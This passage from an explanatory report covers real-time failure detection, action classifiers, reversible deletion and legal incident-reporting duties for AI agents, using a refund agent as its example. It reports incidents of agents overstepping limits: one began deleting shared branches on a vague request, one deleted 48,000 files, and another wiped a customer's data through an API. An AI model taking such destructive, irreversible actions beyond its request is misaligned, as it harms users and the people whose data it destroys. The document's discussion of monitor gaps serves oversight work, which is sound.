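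A second model can also check an action before it takes effect. Anthropic describes an automatic mode for Claude Code in which a classifier blocks risky actions. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and the agent started deleting them from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Like any monitor, it will miss some cases. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

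Railway chose to make deletions reversible. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API used by the agent gave them no time. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48 hours for both. After such a change, time to detection matters again, because someone has to notice the deletion and undo it within 48 hours.

The refund desk can create its own deadline by holding payments above a certain amount until the next morning and comparing them with the warehouse records overnight. Wrong payments found this way cost almost nothing, but some customers wait a day longer for their money. The retailer also has to test the undo procedure before it is needed. PocketOS learned only after the deletion which of its backups still worked.

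### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

The refund agent's actions differ in how much damage they can do, so they don't all need the same protection. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 Partnership on AI report by authors from companies, universities and civil society groups, offers a way to sort them. Real-time failure detection is software that monitors an agent as it works, flags anything abnormal, and either halts the agent or calls a person. The need for it depends on three factors.

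| Factor | Less need for detection | More need for detection | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Scheduling, summarizing | Access to sensitive financial data, regulated high-risk work | Fairly high, because it handles payments and customers' data |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo the action | Work in a test environment | Financial transactions, deleting data, sending messages | Low once the money has left |
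| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Fixed tools and workflows | Choosing and combining tools freely, memory that lasts between sessions | Limited, if it has only a lookup tool and a payment tool |

Partnership on AI recommends controls before an action, during it and across a series of steps, because no single control catches everything. For the refund agent, these could be a check of the amount before payment, a limit on the time and cost of each run, and a daily comparison of all payments with the warehouse records.

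The framework is useful for deciding where to look first, but it gives no numbers, so the retailer still needs the loss calculation to judge whether a 76% detection rate is enough for a $240 refund. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly calibrated monitors may overwhelm the people who use them.

Reversibility is harder to judge than the table suggests. The report classes deleting data as irreversible and actions through another company's API as reversible, though it notes that the latter can depend on conditions. PocketOS's data was deleted through Railway's API, so the deletion fits both categories. Whether a customer could undo such a deletion depended on whether the command came through Railway's website or its API. The retailer therefore has to check each tool by undoing a real action taken with it, and repeat the check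 when the supplier changes the tool.

The records that such controls need may also be missing. In a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the software frameworks companies use to build agents don't consistently produce the records needed to monitor them.

### Legal duties before release and after failure

Three laws come close to requiring visible failures, though the refund agent probably falls outside all of them.

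The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market, including a plan for monitoring it after release. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, but not handling ordinary retail refunds.

The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

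California and New York laws require developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, to report critical safety incidents. A company that uses such a model to pay refunds has no duty to report under either law.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | In general 15 days after becoming aware of it, and sooner in the gravest cases | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
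| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, after a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, after a critical safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

A company can report only the incidents it notices, and the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company learns of it. The backups of Wu's assistant failed for 60 days before anyone noticed. If a reportable incident stayed hidden for that long, a company under a 15-day rule could report it 75 days after it began and still be on time.

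Reporting duties can discourage monitoring, since a company that detects more incidents has to report more of them. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops complained about a lack of incentives to report incidents. The European monitoring plan addresses this better because it requires the provider to look for problems. But none of the three laws sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum time to detection, so a company can meet every reporting deadline and still miss most of its failures.
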